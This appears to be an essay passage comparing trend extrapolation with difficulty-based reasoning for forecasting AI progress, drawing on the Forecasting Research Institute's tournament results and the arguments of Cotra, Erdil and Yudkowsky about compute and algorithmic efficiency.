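The best general argument for extrapolation is that people rarely beat it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve from the 2022 tournament, which covered climate, weapons and other subjects as well as AI. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the rule either. This is partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, so the result may not apply to a field that changes as quickly as AI.

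The forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress and spending. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. The superforecasters also expected the largest training run to cost about $35 million by the end of 2024, but Epoch AI's estimates had already passed that figure by 2023. Several teams had argued that spending was levelling off or that companies would soon see little profit in it. These were sensible reasons to forecast below the trend, but extrapolating the trend would have been more accurate.

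A forecast made by extending a trend depends on which estimate of the trend is extended. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling in less than four months. Later work with more data, cited by Hadshar, found a doubling time of about six months. Cotra expected a billion-dollar training run by 2025, which was consistent with the older trend, but in 2022 she became less confident in that forecast.

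Ege Erdil argues against relying on extrapolation in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). He accepts that extending a trend is often the more reliable way to predict how fast AI will improve at tasks it already does with some competence. But he objects that there is hardly any trend to extend for tasks AI can't do at all or does very badly, and he expects most of the economic value of future AI to come from those tasks.

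Erdil's examples are forecasts that treated future AI as a better version of existing AI. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules, shortly before deep learning made that assumption obsolete. AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do included none of today's most notable abilities, such as answering questions, programming and mathematics. Extending a straight line through scores that are still near zero can put success decades away, but scores on such tasks have often risen suddenly.

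Instead, Erdil reasons from the difficulty of the task, using the brain as proof of what is possible. The brain runs on about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and learns for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so its training takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. AI developers already have that much compute, and enough data for most tasks, so they must lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumes that finding one will take more total compute than the field has already used (perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP) but no more than 10⁴⁵ FLOP, which he takes as a limit on evolution's search. He spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in between. If cumulative compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the remaining 15 or more orders of magnitude. That gives up to a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then, which he halves to allow for errors in the model. He considers the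 resulting 10% too low, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

This avoids assuming a rate of algorithmic progress, but it has other weaknesses. No evidence supports spreading the probability evenly across those orders of magnitude. The calculation also still depends on a trend, because it extrapolates compute to 2030. And most of Erdil's failed forecasts extended a list of abilities or a general impression of progress rather than a measured efficiency curve. Cotra's model combined both approaches. She estimated the requirement by reasoning from the brain, then used trends to work out when developers could meet it. Her clearest error was in the trend for algorithms.

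Changing baselines are a more direct problem for the efficiency curve. The measured rate depends on the reference algorithm, the test and whether post-training counts. A forecaster who replaces 3× with 10× because the newer figure includes reasoning also has to restate the requirement in the same terms. Otherwise the forecast date moves closer partly because the definition changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related objection to Cotra's report, arguing that a new paradigm might make the whole calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that, as of 2026, no such shift has occurred and progress has stayed fairly measurable. He also credits Yudkowsky with seeing that AGI could arrive before 2050 with or without a new paradigm, since researchers would look for one if the current paradigm were slow to produce results.

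I think extending the trend line is the better method for questions about existing capabilities over the next year or two, such as how soon a smaller company can afford to train a model like today's best. We already know the task is possible, and trends in compute and research effort are unlikely to change completely in that time. The forecast should be based on recent catch-up rates for similar models and give a wide range. Even over this short period, forecasts that assume 2× and 50× a year differ by a factor of 25 after one year and 625 after two.

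The trend line can't show how much effective compute a capability requires if no model has it yet. Forecasters have to estimate that, however roughly, from the difficulty of the task, and can then use the line to estimate when developers will have enough. This works best for a few years ahead, while training budgets are still growing at close to their recent pace. Over a decade or more, the outcome depends on whether growth in compute slows, how much AI contributes to research, and whether a new paradigm arrives. A constant rate leaves out all of these, so building several scenarios with different rates is better than extending one line to a single date.
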